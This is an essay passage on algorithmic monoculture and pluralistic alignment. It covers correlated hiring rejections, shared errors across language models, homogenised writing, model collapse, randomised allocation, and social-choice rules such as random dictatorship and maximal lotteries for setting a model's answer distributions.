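In a simulation, pymetrics ran 939 real applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant passed at least 52. But applicants who chose among jobs like those they had actually sought would need to apply to 25 to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%. If the decisions were independent, 10 applications would be enough.

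The records also show how an average can hide disparities in individual positions. Across all positions, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio that passes the four-fifths test American regulators use. But 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants when assessed individually, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

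Bommasani and colleagues' data show that rejections coincide. But they had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so some of the people rejected everywhere may have been unsuited to every job they applied for.

### The number of jobs stays the same

Hedden and Raghavan argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that monoculture in hiring excludes no more people than a variety of algorithms does. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without a job whichever algorithms the firms use, because a firm that loses its first choice hires the next person on its list. The example of the ten employers avoids this limit only because it counts people who pass a screen rather than people who are hired.

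Monoculture can still change who gets nothing, and some people benefit from it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market of 60 applicants and 30 firms with one job each. When every firm used the same language model, successful applicants ended up at firms they liked better, because the same people got many offers and could choose. With a shared model, sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled a person's chance of a job, compared with a sevenfold increase when firms ranked people at random. A shared model therefore reduces the advantage of people who have time to apply widely. Firms did worse because they hired fewer of the applicants whom human raters had scored highest.

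I find no similar comfort for product recommendations.

A person can take only one job, so other employers have to hire someone else, but a software company can sell to every customer. If every chatbot favours the same accounting program, its rivals can lose nearly all the recommendations. Hedden and Raghavan concede a similar point about film awards, which could all go to the same actor.

### A better algorithm that leaves everyone worse off

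*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that employers who adopt the same algorithm because it is more accurate can end up making worse decisions overall.

In one model of hiring, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own judgement or an algorithm that gives the same ranking to any firm that uses it. The second firm hires the highest-ranked person left on its list.

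Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. In the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors, each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed number. Suppose that number is 2 for private judgement and 2.15 for the algorithm. Private judgement then puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm 59.5%. The table gives the average value of the person your firm hires.

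| Your firm uses | Rival uses its own judgement | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own judgement | 1.241 | 1.230 |
| The algorithm | 1.272 | 1.233 |

Your firm gains by adopting the algorithm whatever its rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both adopt it and end up with 1.233 instead of 1.241. They do worse because the firm that chooses second has to take the algorithm's second choice, when a fresh opinion might have corrected the algorithm's mistakes.

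Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that some algorithm will set this trap, however good private judgement is, if two conditions hold:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on each list is better on average than the second choice on the same list. This makes a second opinion worth having.
- The firm that hires second does better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate, because a less accurate rival leaves better people behind.

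The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as private judgement. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would rather stay independent. As the algorithm's accuracy rises, that firm eventually becomes indifferent between the two. If both firms adopt the algorithm at this point, each gets what an independent firm would get against a rival with the algorithm. By the second condition, that is less than an independent firm gets against another independent firm. A slightly more accurate algorithm makes both firms strictly prefer it, but most of the loss remains.

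The conditions don't always hold. Under Plackett–Luce, another common model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and with 15 candidates and certain kinds of error it can help. The losses are also modest, at less than 1% in the table and about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples. If the algorithm is much more accurate than private judgement, sharing it is best. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

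### Do different companies' models make the same mistakes?

Asking a second chatbot to check the first is less useful if both tend to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that on a newer test of Colombian law, models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of those questions right, fewer than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one model answered correctly 98.4% of the time.

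Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the overlap as a number of independent opinions:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their average correlation was 0.391, so the nine were worth 2.18 votes. Adding more models of the same kind could never bring the total above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time, whereas agreement among nine independent judges would have been right almost every time.

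Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, also found shared failures among 67 more recent models from 21 providers. On open-ended mathematics, all 67 failed on the same 5.2% of questions, while a statistical model that allowed for correlated errors predicted 2.3%.

Part of this overlap may only mean that some questions are hard for everyone. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the data on the 71 models, plus one more, and adjusted for question difficulty. Much of the correlation disappeared, and some turned slightly negative. But they had to infer difficulty from which questions the models missed, so a weakness shared by every model would make a question look hard. They demonstrate this with OpenAI's models, which seemed unrelated when compared only with one another. The correlation emerged as other companies' models were added.

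Kohli avoided this circularity by measuring difficulty by how much people disagreed. Difficulty measured this way explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. This suggests that the overlap is real, at least on this task, though the questions that divide people may not be the ones that are hard for models.

All these tests use questions with accepted answers. For open-ended requests, the dispute over whether models form a "hivemind" lacked human answers for comparison. A 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, compared models with people on creative tasks and found that the models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did.

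### People who write with a model

If models suggest similar ideas to everyone, people's own writing may converge. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Some wrote without help, some could get one idea from GPT-4, and others could get up to five. Readers rated stories by writers with access to five ideas 8.1% more novel than unaided stories. But stories by writers offered one idea were 10.7% more similar to one another than unaided stories. Each writer has a reason to accept the help, much as each firm has a reason to adopt the shared algorithm, but readers of the whole collection get less variety.

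*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) compared essays that 38 people wrote alone, with a base model, or with a version tuned on human feedback. Only the tuned model made the essays significantly more alike. The passages people wrote themselves stayed about as varied as when they worked alone, so the similarity came mainly from the model's text. This fits the evidence that tuning narrows the range of a model's answers, though both models are now very old.

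A larger experiment found the opposite effect on variety. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) showed more than 800 people ideas from earlier participants, in some cases mixed with ideas from a model. Heavy exposure to the model's ideas made people's ideas more diverse as a group, but not more creative individually. The findings may differ because a model's idea can add variety to a list of human examples but reduce the variety of the results when everyone starts from it.

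### When answers become training data

Model-written text ends up online, where developers may collect it to train later models. Rare views could then fade by chance. If a view appears in 1% of texts and the next model learns from only 100 of them, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 contains it. With billions of texts, this hardly matters for any view that more than a handful of people hold.

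The other is sharpening, which more data doesn't fix. Suppose 10% of human texts express a view, and each model sharpens what it learns as much as a temperature of 0.5 would. The first model expresses the view 1.2% of the time. A second model trained only on the first one's text expresses it about 0.015% of the time. If half of every new training set is fresh human writing, the view settles at about 5% of the training text and 0.3% of the models' answers. That calculation assumes that human writers keep expressing the view as often as before.

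In laboratory experiments, the effect of training on model output depends on whether human data is kept in the mix. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, trained a series of models on their predecessors' output and found that rare content disappeared first. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept the original human data and added model text to it, which prevented the collapse. Neither experiment tracked opinions on the real web. Developers do train models on other models' answers, and Olmo 3's output became much less varied at that stage, but its developers chose those answers deliberately rather than collecting them from the public internet.

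A shared system's recommendations can also limit the evidence it later receives. If the first few buyers of a good product are unlucky, the system may stop recommending it. Nobody then buys it again, so there is no new evidence to correct the mistake. Hedden and Raghavan prove, for a simple model with two options, that separate groups who don't share information will identify the better option more often in the long run than one group that shares everything. They regard this as perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. They also note that real platforms test uncertain options, and that a few customers with unusual tastes can supply the missing evidence.

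### The case for a lottery

Some philosophers propose deliberate randomness as a remedy. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that an arbitrary decision by one employer usually wrongs nobody, but that the same arbitrary rule applied everywhere can shut one person out of a broad range of opportunities. In later work that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, Creel argues that the people shut out could reasonably reject such a system if a cheap alternative would shut out fewer people, and suggests that each firm randomise.

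In the example of the ten employers, suppose each one gives a random 20% of rejected applicants a second look and lets the qualified ones through. The share of qualified people rejected by all ten falls from 30% to 3.2%. The employers must pick these applicants independently, because if all ten picked the same ones, the share would fall only to 24%.

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) extends the case to scarce goods in general. It draws on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that when people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, fairness requires giving them equal chances of getting it. When claims are unequal, Broome favours a weighted lottery, in which people with stronger claims have better chances.

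An obvious objection to a lottery is that it can select the weaker applicant. Suppose one applicant has an 80% chance of doing a job well and another has 60%. Always choosing the first gives an 80% success rate, while a lottery weighted by those figures gives about 71%. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires accepting the lower rate when one applicant has a plainly stronger claim. They add that even if the ideal were to give the applicants 90% and 10% chances of selection, choosing the stronger one would come closer to that ideal than tossing a coin.

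Defenders can reply that the loss depends on the gap between the two chances. If they were 71% and 70%, the same lottery would lower the success rate by only half a percentage point, and a model's scores are seldom accurate enough for a difference that small to be meaningful. But a lottery confined to near-ties does little for the people who suffer most from a shared error, those whom every model wrongly scores far below the rest.

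Language models already add some randomness through sampling, so two employers who use the same model may get different decisions on the same application. But the odds of each decision come from the model's training and the temperature setting, and nobody has weighed them against the applicants' claims to the job. A lottery would be fair only if someone had chosen its odds and could defend them.

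## Is matching a population's answers a coherent goal?

If developers had to choose and defend the odds of each answer, an obvious choice would be to match the share of people who hold each view. The model would then neither amplify the majority nor silence a minority. This goal makes sense for a model that stands in for a public, as in a simulated survey, but much less sense for one that advises one person at a time.

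### The goal and its rivals

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the goal of distributional calibration as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where x is a question, y a possible answer and g a group of people. The left side is the probability that the model gives the answer, and the right side is the share of the group who give it. Papers also call this goal distributional pluralism or distributional alignment.

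The ≈ sign doesn't specify how close the match must be. Suppose people split 55, 20, 15 and 10% over four answers, and a model gives those answers 55, 30, 15 and 0% of the time. Only a tenth of the probability is misallocated, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten holds.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, contrast matching a population's answers with two other goals. Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers in one response. It is named after the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. Developers may add restrictions, for instance on safety. Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a perspective that the user or developer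 specifies, such as a culture or a school of philosophy.

A model can meet one of these goals and fail the others. It might list every reasonable view without saying how common each one is, or give each answer as often as the public does but argue badly for a particular side when asked. Researchers have studied the goals unevenly. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers up to October 2026 that named both a goal and a real population to test it against, and only four tested whether models cover the range of reasonable views.

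### One survey, four ways to answer

The imagined survey on reducing income inequality had the same split: 55% chose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income, and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. Suppose a million people with views in these proportions ask a model for the best policy.

| What the model does | What one user gets | What the million users get | Users whose own first choice appears |
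|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the leader | The minimum wage | The minimum wage 1,000,000 times | 550,000 |
| Draws by share | One policy at random | About 550,000, 200,000, 150,000 and 100,000 answers for the four policies | About 375,000 |
| Lists all four with their shares | Four policies and the support for each | All four policies in every answer | 1,000,000 |
| Asks what the user values | The policy that fits those values | The same totals as drawing by share | 1,000,000 |

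If a model gives each answer as often as the share of people who prefer it, fewer people get their own first choice than if it always gives the most popular answer. Each group gets its own policy only as often as its share, so the model recommends the minimum wage to 55% of its supporters and lower taxes to only 10% of the people who want them. It also tells 90,000 people who prefer something else to support lower taxes.

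The table also shows a gap in the formula, which compares totals but not who gets which answer. Drawing answers by share, regardless of the user, produces the same totals as asking users about their values and fitting the answer to each one, so both methods match the population perfectly.

Agreeing with users doesn't always benefit them. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that fitting answers to each person can narrow what people hear and reinforce what they already think. Asking users about their values can also go wrong if the model stereotypes them based on a brief reply. Of the four methods, only a list of views shows everyone both their own view and the others.

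### Which public, and who picks it?

Sorensen and colleagues concede that calibration needs a target population and ask who that would be for a general model such as ChatGPT. Santurkar and colleagues point out that some groups, such as Democrats and Republicans on guns, differ so much that a model can't match them all. Pooling such groups can represent all of them badly. In the international surveys, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians put a strong economy ahead of a good democracy. A model that gave the two countries equal weight would have a target of 62%, which is 21 points away from each country's figure.

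A developer could instead match the shares in each user's own country. The same question then arises within each country, because its regions, religions and generations also disagree. Finer groups also contain fewer survey respondents. If 10% of a sample of 1,000 choose an answer, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. In a subgroup of 50 it is about 8 points, so the true share could be from 2% to 18%.

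The best reply is that a model always has some output distribution, which will resemble some populations more than others. Naming the population at least lets people see the choice and dispute it. This is a good argument for declaring a reference distribution, but it equally supports declaring that the model gives answers equal shares or draws on a list of reasonable views. It also doesn't settle who should choose. At present the developer chooses by default, and a government that took over the choice could pick a population whose majority view it likes.

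### Do the shares depend on the question?

A survey's shares depend partly on how it words the question and which answers it offers. Suppose the survey had split the higher minimum wage into small, medium and large rises, chosen by 19, 18 and 18% of respondents. Job training would then lead with 20%. A model that always gave the most popular answer would switch to job training, although nobody had changed their mind. A model that matched the survey's shares would still recommend some rise in the minimum wage 55% of the time, so matching is more stable in this respect than always giving the most popular answer.

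A population's answers also depend on how the question is worded. "Lower taxes on the wealthy" would probably win more support as "lower taxes on investment", and neither version gives the true share. Wu and Bodhwani treat the human side of the formula as an estimate that depends on the wording, the date and how the pollster weighted the sample. They add that people can't choose a view the poll doesn't include.

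Matching a population's answers to one question, asked in one way on one date, is a coherent but narrow goal. People rarely type survey questions into a chatbot, and Sorensen and colleagues note that for many open-ended requests there may be no data on how often people would give each response. The model's distribution is also unstable, because models' answers to survey questions shift with the order of the options.

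### The flat Earth and other minority views

Wagner and Abend (2026) object to matching in *Express Your Doubts*. Using figures based on a 2022 survey of American adults, they imagine a model that answers "Earth is round" 80% of the time, "Earth is flat" 10% of the time and "Not sure" 10% of the time. This model matches the population, but if a million people asked it, it would tell about 100,000 of them that the Earth is flat.

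Sorensen and colleagues suggest handling harmful opinions, a related problem, by drawing only from reasonable answers. If the developer removes "flat" and rescales the rest, the model answers "round" 89% of the time and "not sure" 11%. That is still wrong, because the evidence available to the model leaves no reason for doubt. Removing "not sure" as well leaves only "round," so there is no distribution to match. On settled questions, the revised goal therefore amounts to accuracy, and someone has to decide which questions are settled before matching begins. Popular support can't be the test, since one person in ten might count as a significant part of the population.

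Wagner and Abend prefer a single response explaining that most people believe the Earth is round, that scientific evidence supports them, and that some people believe it is flat. This avoids misleading one user in ten, but most of the response is about what people believe, when the user asked about the Earth and "round" would be enough. Their kind of answer suits the inequality question better, because informed people disagree about it.

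Harmful opinions raise a similar problem even where no fact is in dispute. Suppose the survey's fourth option were expelling an ethnic minority. A model that matched the survey would recommend this to 100,000 people. If the developer excluded it, the shares of the other three options would rise to about 61%, 22% and 17%. The developer's decision about what to exclude would then matter more than the survey, because it would determine whether an opinion on the border of acceptability appeared 100,000 times or never.

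This objection applies to the rival goals too. A list of reasonable views needs the same boundary, and an opinion that was only just acceptable would appear in all million answers. Sorensen and colleagues warn that such lists can create a false balance between strong and weak positions, and suggest stating how well supported or certain each one is. Steerable models also need a boundary, because developers have to decide which perspectives users may request.

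### Is a random opinion any use to the person who gets it?

Wagner and Abend argue that even if every opinion is legitimate, sampling hides the variety it is supposed to represent. A user who is told that lower taxes are the best policy sees one confident recommendation and no sign that the model would have said something else nine times out of ten.

The model could disclose that it drew the answer at random and that 10% of people share it. But a user who learns this will want to know what the other 90% think, so the model might as well list the different answers people give.

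Random answers are easier to defend when nobody relies on them for a decision. Halpern and colleagues note that drawing from a mixture of models trained on different preferences keeps answers varied over repeated use, which can be particularly valuable in creative work. If a million people ask for a metaphor about time, nobody is worse off for getting a weaver instead of a river, and readers get more variety. But variety doesn't require matching how often people would give each answer. If 80% of people would say "river", a model that matched them would still say "river" 80% of the time.

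Sometimes the model also can't give a list, because a form accepts only one word or an agent has to buy one product. It could reasonably draw an answer at random or ask the user first. For an important purchase, most people would probably rather be asked.

### Right totals, wrong people

A model can match a population's overall answers and still misrepresent the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80% choose option A and one in which 20% do. The model gives 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. It is 60 points off for each group, but a test of the whole population finds no error because the overall share is 50% in both cases.

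Methods that estimate a population's answers by combining those of its communities are exposed to this problem. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes a system that combines models of different communities, weighting each by its share of the population, such as the shares of Democrats and Republicans. Even if the weights are right, the method depends on each model representing its community well, which is a strong assumption and hard to test.

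A model can get the links between one person's opinions wrong in the same way. Suppose the 55% who want a higher minimum wage are exactly the people who want stronger unions. A model that draws the two answers independently will match the 55% on both questions, but only about 30% of its simulated people will support both policies and 20% neither. The remaining half or so will support one without the other. No real person in the example holds that combination, so a campaign that tested its message on this simulated public would plan for a large group of voters who don't exist.

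The formula allows a developer to include a person's earlier answers in the prompt, so that x covers the first question and its answer when the model samples an answer to the second. But the developer then needs to know how people with each combination of earlier answers respond, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations, more than the number of people in many surveys.

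### Simulating a public and advising a person

Most of these objections concern advice. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism mainly for work in which the model represents a population, such as simulating a society with many artificial people or testing a survey before paying for real respondents. In that work, the model should express false or unpleasant opinions as often as the population does, including mistaken beliefs about the shape of the Earth.

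Whether a language model should match a population's answers depends on how the answers will be used. Suppose 30% of parents in a region would refuse a new vaccine. A health agency that tests a leaflet on 100 simulated parents needs about 30 of them to refuse. The same distribution would be dangerous for a real parent who asks whether to vaccinate a child, because that parent needs an answer based on medical evidence, not a 30% chance of advice to refuse.

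*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) argues that in policy design, public communication and health guidance, it is often more useful to estimate the population's distribution of opinion than to give one representative answer. That holds for people planning a campaign, but not for a patient who asks what to do. The paper's method suits planners because it combines predictions from several demographic perspectives into an estimate of the whole distribution, so nobody has to receive a randomly chosen opinion.

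Planners may not need samples. Wagner and Abend recommend that models write out the probabilities instead, an approach they call second-order prediction. Models are often better at stating what share of a population gives each answer than at reproducing those shares through sampling. A simulation still needs samples, because each artificial person must hold particular opinions and act on them.

The wording of a request doesn't always show which task the user wants. "What would a typical voter say?" could be a request for a guess about one voter. The best guess is always the minimum wage, which is right 55% of the time, while drawing answers in proportion to their population shares would be right only 37.5% of the time. Wagner and Abend therefore argue that a model's concentration on one answer may be optimal when the prompt calls for a prediction. The same concentration would badly distort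 a simulation of 1,000 voters. Before judging a model against population shares, a researcher has to establish that it was supposed to simulate people rather than guess or advise.

### A ballot drawn from a hat

Drawing answers in proportion to their support is called random dictatorship in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The method draws one ballot at random and adopts its first choice. If 55% of the ballots rank the minimum wage first, it wins with a probability of 55%.

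This rule gives nobody a reason to lie. A ballot matters only if it comes out of the hat, and then its first choice wins, so naming anything but your real favourite can only hurt you. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that hardly any other rule has this property. The relevant version of the theorem, which he credits to Hugo Sonnenschein, has these conditions:

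- The community must choose exactly one of at least three options.
- Every voter ranks all the options without ties, and these rankings alone determine each option's probability.
- No voter can ever gain by misreporting a ranking, however strong or weak the preferences behind it.
- If everyone ranks one option below another, the lower one has no chance of winning.

Any rule that meets all these conditions picks a voter at random, with fixed probabilities, and adopts that voter's top choice, making that voter a dictator. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, add the requirement that the rule treat all voters alike. Every voter must then have the same chance of being picked, so the rule must choose each answer with a probability equal to the share of voters who rank it first.

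Dropping the last condition allows other honest rules. For example, the community could pick two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. But if everyone disliked both options, one of them would still win.

Gibbard saw the theorem as a negative result, though someone could read it as a proof that models should match the population. He called the hat "unattractive" and judged every rule of this general kind "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions". He argued that a community has to give up too much to get a rule that nobody can manipulate.

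The theorem doesn't fit a chatbot well either. It applies when a group must choose one option, such as which bridge to build, but a chatbot can describe four policies or give different people different answers. Misreporting to influence the model is also a concern only when people know their answers will affect it. Raters may have a reason to do this, but people who answered an opinion poll years ago did not.

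Ties cause another problem, because people are often indifferent between two good products. Gibbard showed that his main result fails when voters can express indifference. Brandl and colleagues proved that, with at least four voters and four options, no extension of random dictatorship to ties can at once treat all voters equally and all options equally, avoid lotteries that everyone would trade for another, and ensure that nobody clearly gains by lying.

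Drawing answers at random is easier to defend for a chatbot than for Gibbard's community, which draws a single ballot that binds everyone, so a policy with 10% support might be imposed on the other 90%. A chatbot draws again in each conversation, so over many conversations each answer comes up about as often as its share of the population. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) that a single model can have the same expected effect on people's welfare as a lottery among models that each serve one person, at least in the limit. They assume that a response's value to each person is a weighted sum of the response's features.

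### What drawing by share gives up

Random dictatorship uses only first choices, so it can miss a compromise that everyone would accept. Suppose everyone ranks job training first or second, and those who rank it second find it 80% as good as their favourite. Policies other than job training and a person's favourite are worth nothing to that person. The table gives the average value to each group, with a favourite worth 1.

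| Group | Always the minimum wage | Draw by share | Always job training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage (55%) | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Job training (20%) | 0.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Basic income (15%) | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Lower taxes (10%) | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.80 |

Every group would prefer certain job training to the draw, even though only a fifth of people put it first. Gibbard proved that, with at least three options, any rule that never rewards lying can leave everyone preferring some other lottery in this way, unless the rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed person always decides.

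Drawing by share also ignores how much people care. Wojtowicz and colleagues explain that a rule nobody can manipulate must not reward people for exaggerating the strength of their preferences. But a rule that ignores strength also ignores real need. In the college-admissions chatbot example, drawing by share would mention the Pell Grant in 20% of answers, because 20% of users may need it. That is far better than the one in a million that preference tuning produced, but four in five of the students who may need the grant still wouldn't be told about it.

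*Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) examines whether a rule can give widely preferred options a better chance if honesty has to be the best strategy only for voters with certain strengths of preference. The improvement is small if those voters include people who find their first and second choices nearly equal. When 90% of voters agree on the best option, the rule can't guarantee that option much more than a 90% chance without dropping the honesty requirement or sometimes choosing an option that everyone ranks below another.

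### Maximal lotteries and proportional learning

Two recent proposals for language models keep the lottery but change its odds. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, favour maximal lotteries. Let M(a, b) be the share of people who prefer a to b minus the share who prefer b to a. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities p such that, for every other set q,

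the sum over all a and b of p(a) × q(b) × M(a, b) ≥ 0

If one answer comes from p and another from q, people on average prefer the answer from p at least as often as the answer from q.

A maximal lottery would give the minimum wage every time in the inequality survey, because 55% of people prefer it to any rival. It mixes answers only when no option beats all the others. This happens when majorities form a cycle, as in this electorate:

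- 40% rank the options A, B, C.
- 35% rank them B, C, A.
- 25% rank them C, A, B.

Majorities prefer A to B by 30 points, B to C by 50 and C to A by 20. The maximal lottery gives A a 50% chance, B 20% and C 30%. So even when the lottery gives several options a chance, its probabilities don't match people's first choices. More people rank B first than rank C first, but the lottery picks B less often.

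Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small base model from Google, using 2,048 invented comparisons of favourite colours. In one test, three of five imaginary voters put blue first, but red had the highest Borda count. After standard RLHF, the model answered red almost every time, while after training towards a maximal lottery it answered blue almost every time. When the preferences formed a symmetrical cycle, the RLHF model gave one arbitrary colour, while the maximal-lottery model gave each colour about a third of the time. These tests had only three possible answers, so they were much simpler than open-ended advice.

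The case for maximal lotteries rests on majority rule and average welfare. Halpern and colleagues report that, among rules that use only anonymous comparisons between pairs of answers, maximal lotteries have the smallest possible worst-case loss of average welfare. The result holds when raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model and their choices closely follow their preferences. It doesn't support matching, because a maximal lottery gives no probability to the answers of 45% of people in the inequality survey.

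Maximal lotteries also give up some protection against lying. Gibbard's theorem makes this unavoidable, because they never pick an option that everyone ranks below another and they aren't random dictatorships. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022) quantifies the conflict for four options. If a rule never rewards lying and gives at least a 30% chance to any option that beats all the others in majority votes, then for some sets of votes it must give a chance of about 20% or more to an option that everyone ranks below another.

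Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim for proportionality instead. They object that when two answers are almost tied, both RLHF without a penalty and maximal lotteries give everything to the one slightly ahead, so a tiny change in opinion can flip every answer. Their central requirement is

probability of an answer ÷ share of people who put it first ≥ α

for every answer, where α = 1 means an exact match and a smaller α allows some shortfall. They also limit how far a group can raise its favourite's probability by misreporting. Random dictatorship meets both requirements perfectly.

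Matching a population's first choices is difficult because developers usually collect comparisons between pairs of answers, which don't reveal first choices. Suppose half of all people rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. People split 50–50 on every pair, and nobody puts B first. If half instead rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, every pair still splits 50–50, but half of the people put B first. A method that uses only the comparisons and treats the answers alike must give B a third of the probability in both cases.

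Kim and colleagues therefore work out which first-choice shares are compatible with the comparisons and choose probabilities close to them. They add a setting that gradually shifts the result from proportional shares towards the option that beats every other, if there is one. If the list of answers is short, a developer could avoid the problem by asking people for their first choice. Halpern and colleagues also cite work showing that, under some conditions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to recover the population's mix of preferences.

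This makes proportionality more practical but doesn't give a reason to want it. Kim and colleagues count only first choices, so their rule can leave out the job-training compromise, as random dictatorship does.

### When the goal is coherent

Matching is a coherent goal when the task is to represent a particular group. The developer has to specify the group, the question, the answer options and the date, and have enough data to estimate what share of the group gives each answer. If the simulated people answer several questions, the relationships between their answers must match too. A trial run of a national survey can meet these conditions.

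"Match what people think" is not a coherent goal for a chatbot that serves the whole world. It doesn't specify which population to match, and the chatbot can't match them all because different groups give each answer at different rates. On questions of fact, the goal is clear enough but wrong, because it requires the chatbot to repeat common mistakes.

Matching a population's answers is a coherent goal when users ask for advice on open questions. A developer could name a population, exclude harmful answers, and sample from the rest in proportion to their support. But a user learns more from reading four options, with the support for each and the reasons behind it, than from getting one at random. The case for sampling this way is strongest where the model must give just one answer, the user has no preference to consult, and no option is clearly better than the others.

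## Can developers set the distribution they want?

Developers can bring a model's answers much closer to target shares when the possible answers form a short list and someone supplies the targets. Researchers have shown this mostly on small models, and there is less evidence for open-ended text. Some methods change the model's probabilities in training, while others change only the prompt or have ordinary software randomly select the final answer.

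### Why temperature can't repair a wrong ranking

Temperature is the easiest setting to change, but it raises every probability to the same power, so the more probable of two options remains more probable at any temperature. Suppose 30% of people prefer A and 70% prefer B, while a model chooses A 80% of the time. Raising the temperature lowers A's share towards 50% but never below it, so the model still chooses A at least 20 points more often than people prefer it. Temperature can change the ranking of answers that have several wordings, but a developer can't use that effect to reach a chosen distribution.

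*Sample What You Say* reports an extreme case in which a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave heads a probability of 67.8% when asked to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time. Changing the temperature could at best lower that to 50%.

Adjusting the temperature can also fail to produce the desired distribution even when the model ranks the answers correctly. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, GPT-4o gave its top answer so much probability on some tasks that a 70–30 split would have needed a temperature near 17, but OpenAI allows a maximum of 2.

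### Soft preference learning

Soft preference learning, which Slocum and colleagues propose, splits the KL penalty into two terms with separate strengths, α and β. Training then maximises

average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

Entropy is the average of −log π(y) over the model's own answers, and it is high when the model spreads its probability widely. Cross-entropy is the average of −log π_ref(y) over the same answers, and it is high when the model gives answers that the starting model rarely gave. If α equals β, the two terms add up to the ordinary KL penalty. If a share p of raters prefers a to b, perfect training gives

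odds of a over b = (starting odds)^(β/α) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/α)

The table shows how often the tuned model would give the majority's answer if β were 0.1 and the starting model gave both answers equally often.

| α | 55% of raters prefer it | 80% of raters prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary tuning) | 88% | 99.9999% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 94% |
| 1 | 55% | 80% |

At α = 1 the model reproduces the raters' shares. The starting model still has a small effect. If it gave the majority's answer only 10% of the time, the 80% in the last row would become 76%.

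In practice, Slocum and colleagues got the best results with α between β and 1, because text quality falls as α rises. They suggest this happens partly because raters' judgements are noisy, and amplifying the majority removes that noise.

The formula gives another reason. Suppose the starting model made a garbled reply a million times less probable than a sensible one. At α = 1 and β = 0.1, the formula raises that ratio to the power 0.1, so the garbled reply is only about four times less probable before the reward is counted. The reward also has less effect, since a reward gap of 3 multiplies the odds in favor of the sensible reply by about ten trillion at α = 0.1 but by only about 20 at α = 1. Because there are far more garbled replies than sensible ones, their small probabilities can add up.

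Slocum and colleagues tested soft preference learning on Mistral-7B, a small open model. They paired three measures of quality with three of variety, and on all nine pairs the method gave a better trade-off than DPO at raised temperatures. On hard school mathematics problems, with 128 attempts at each, it beat DPO by 10%. DPO did best on the easy and medium problems.

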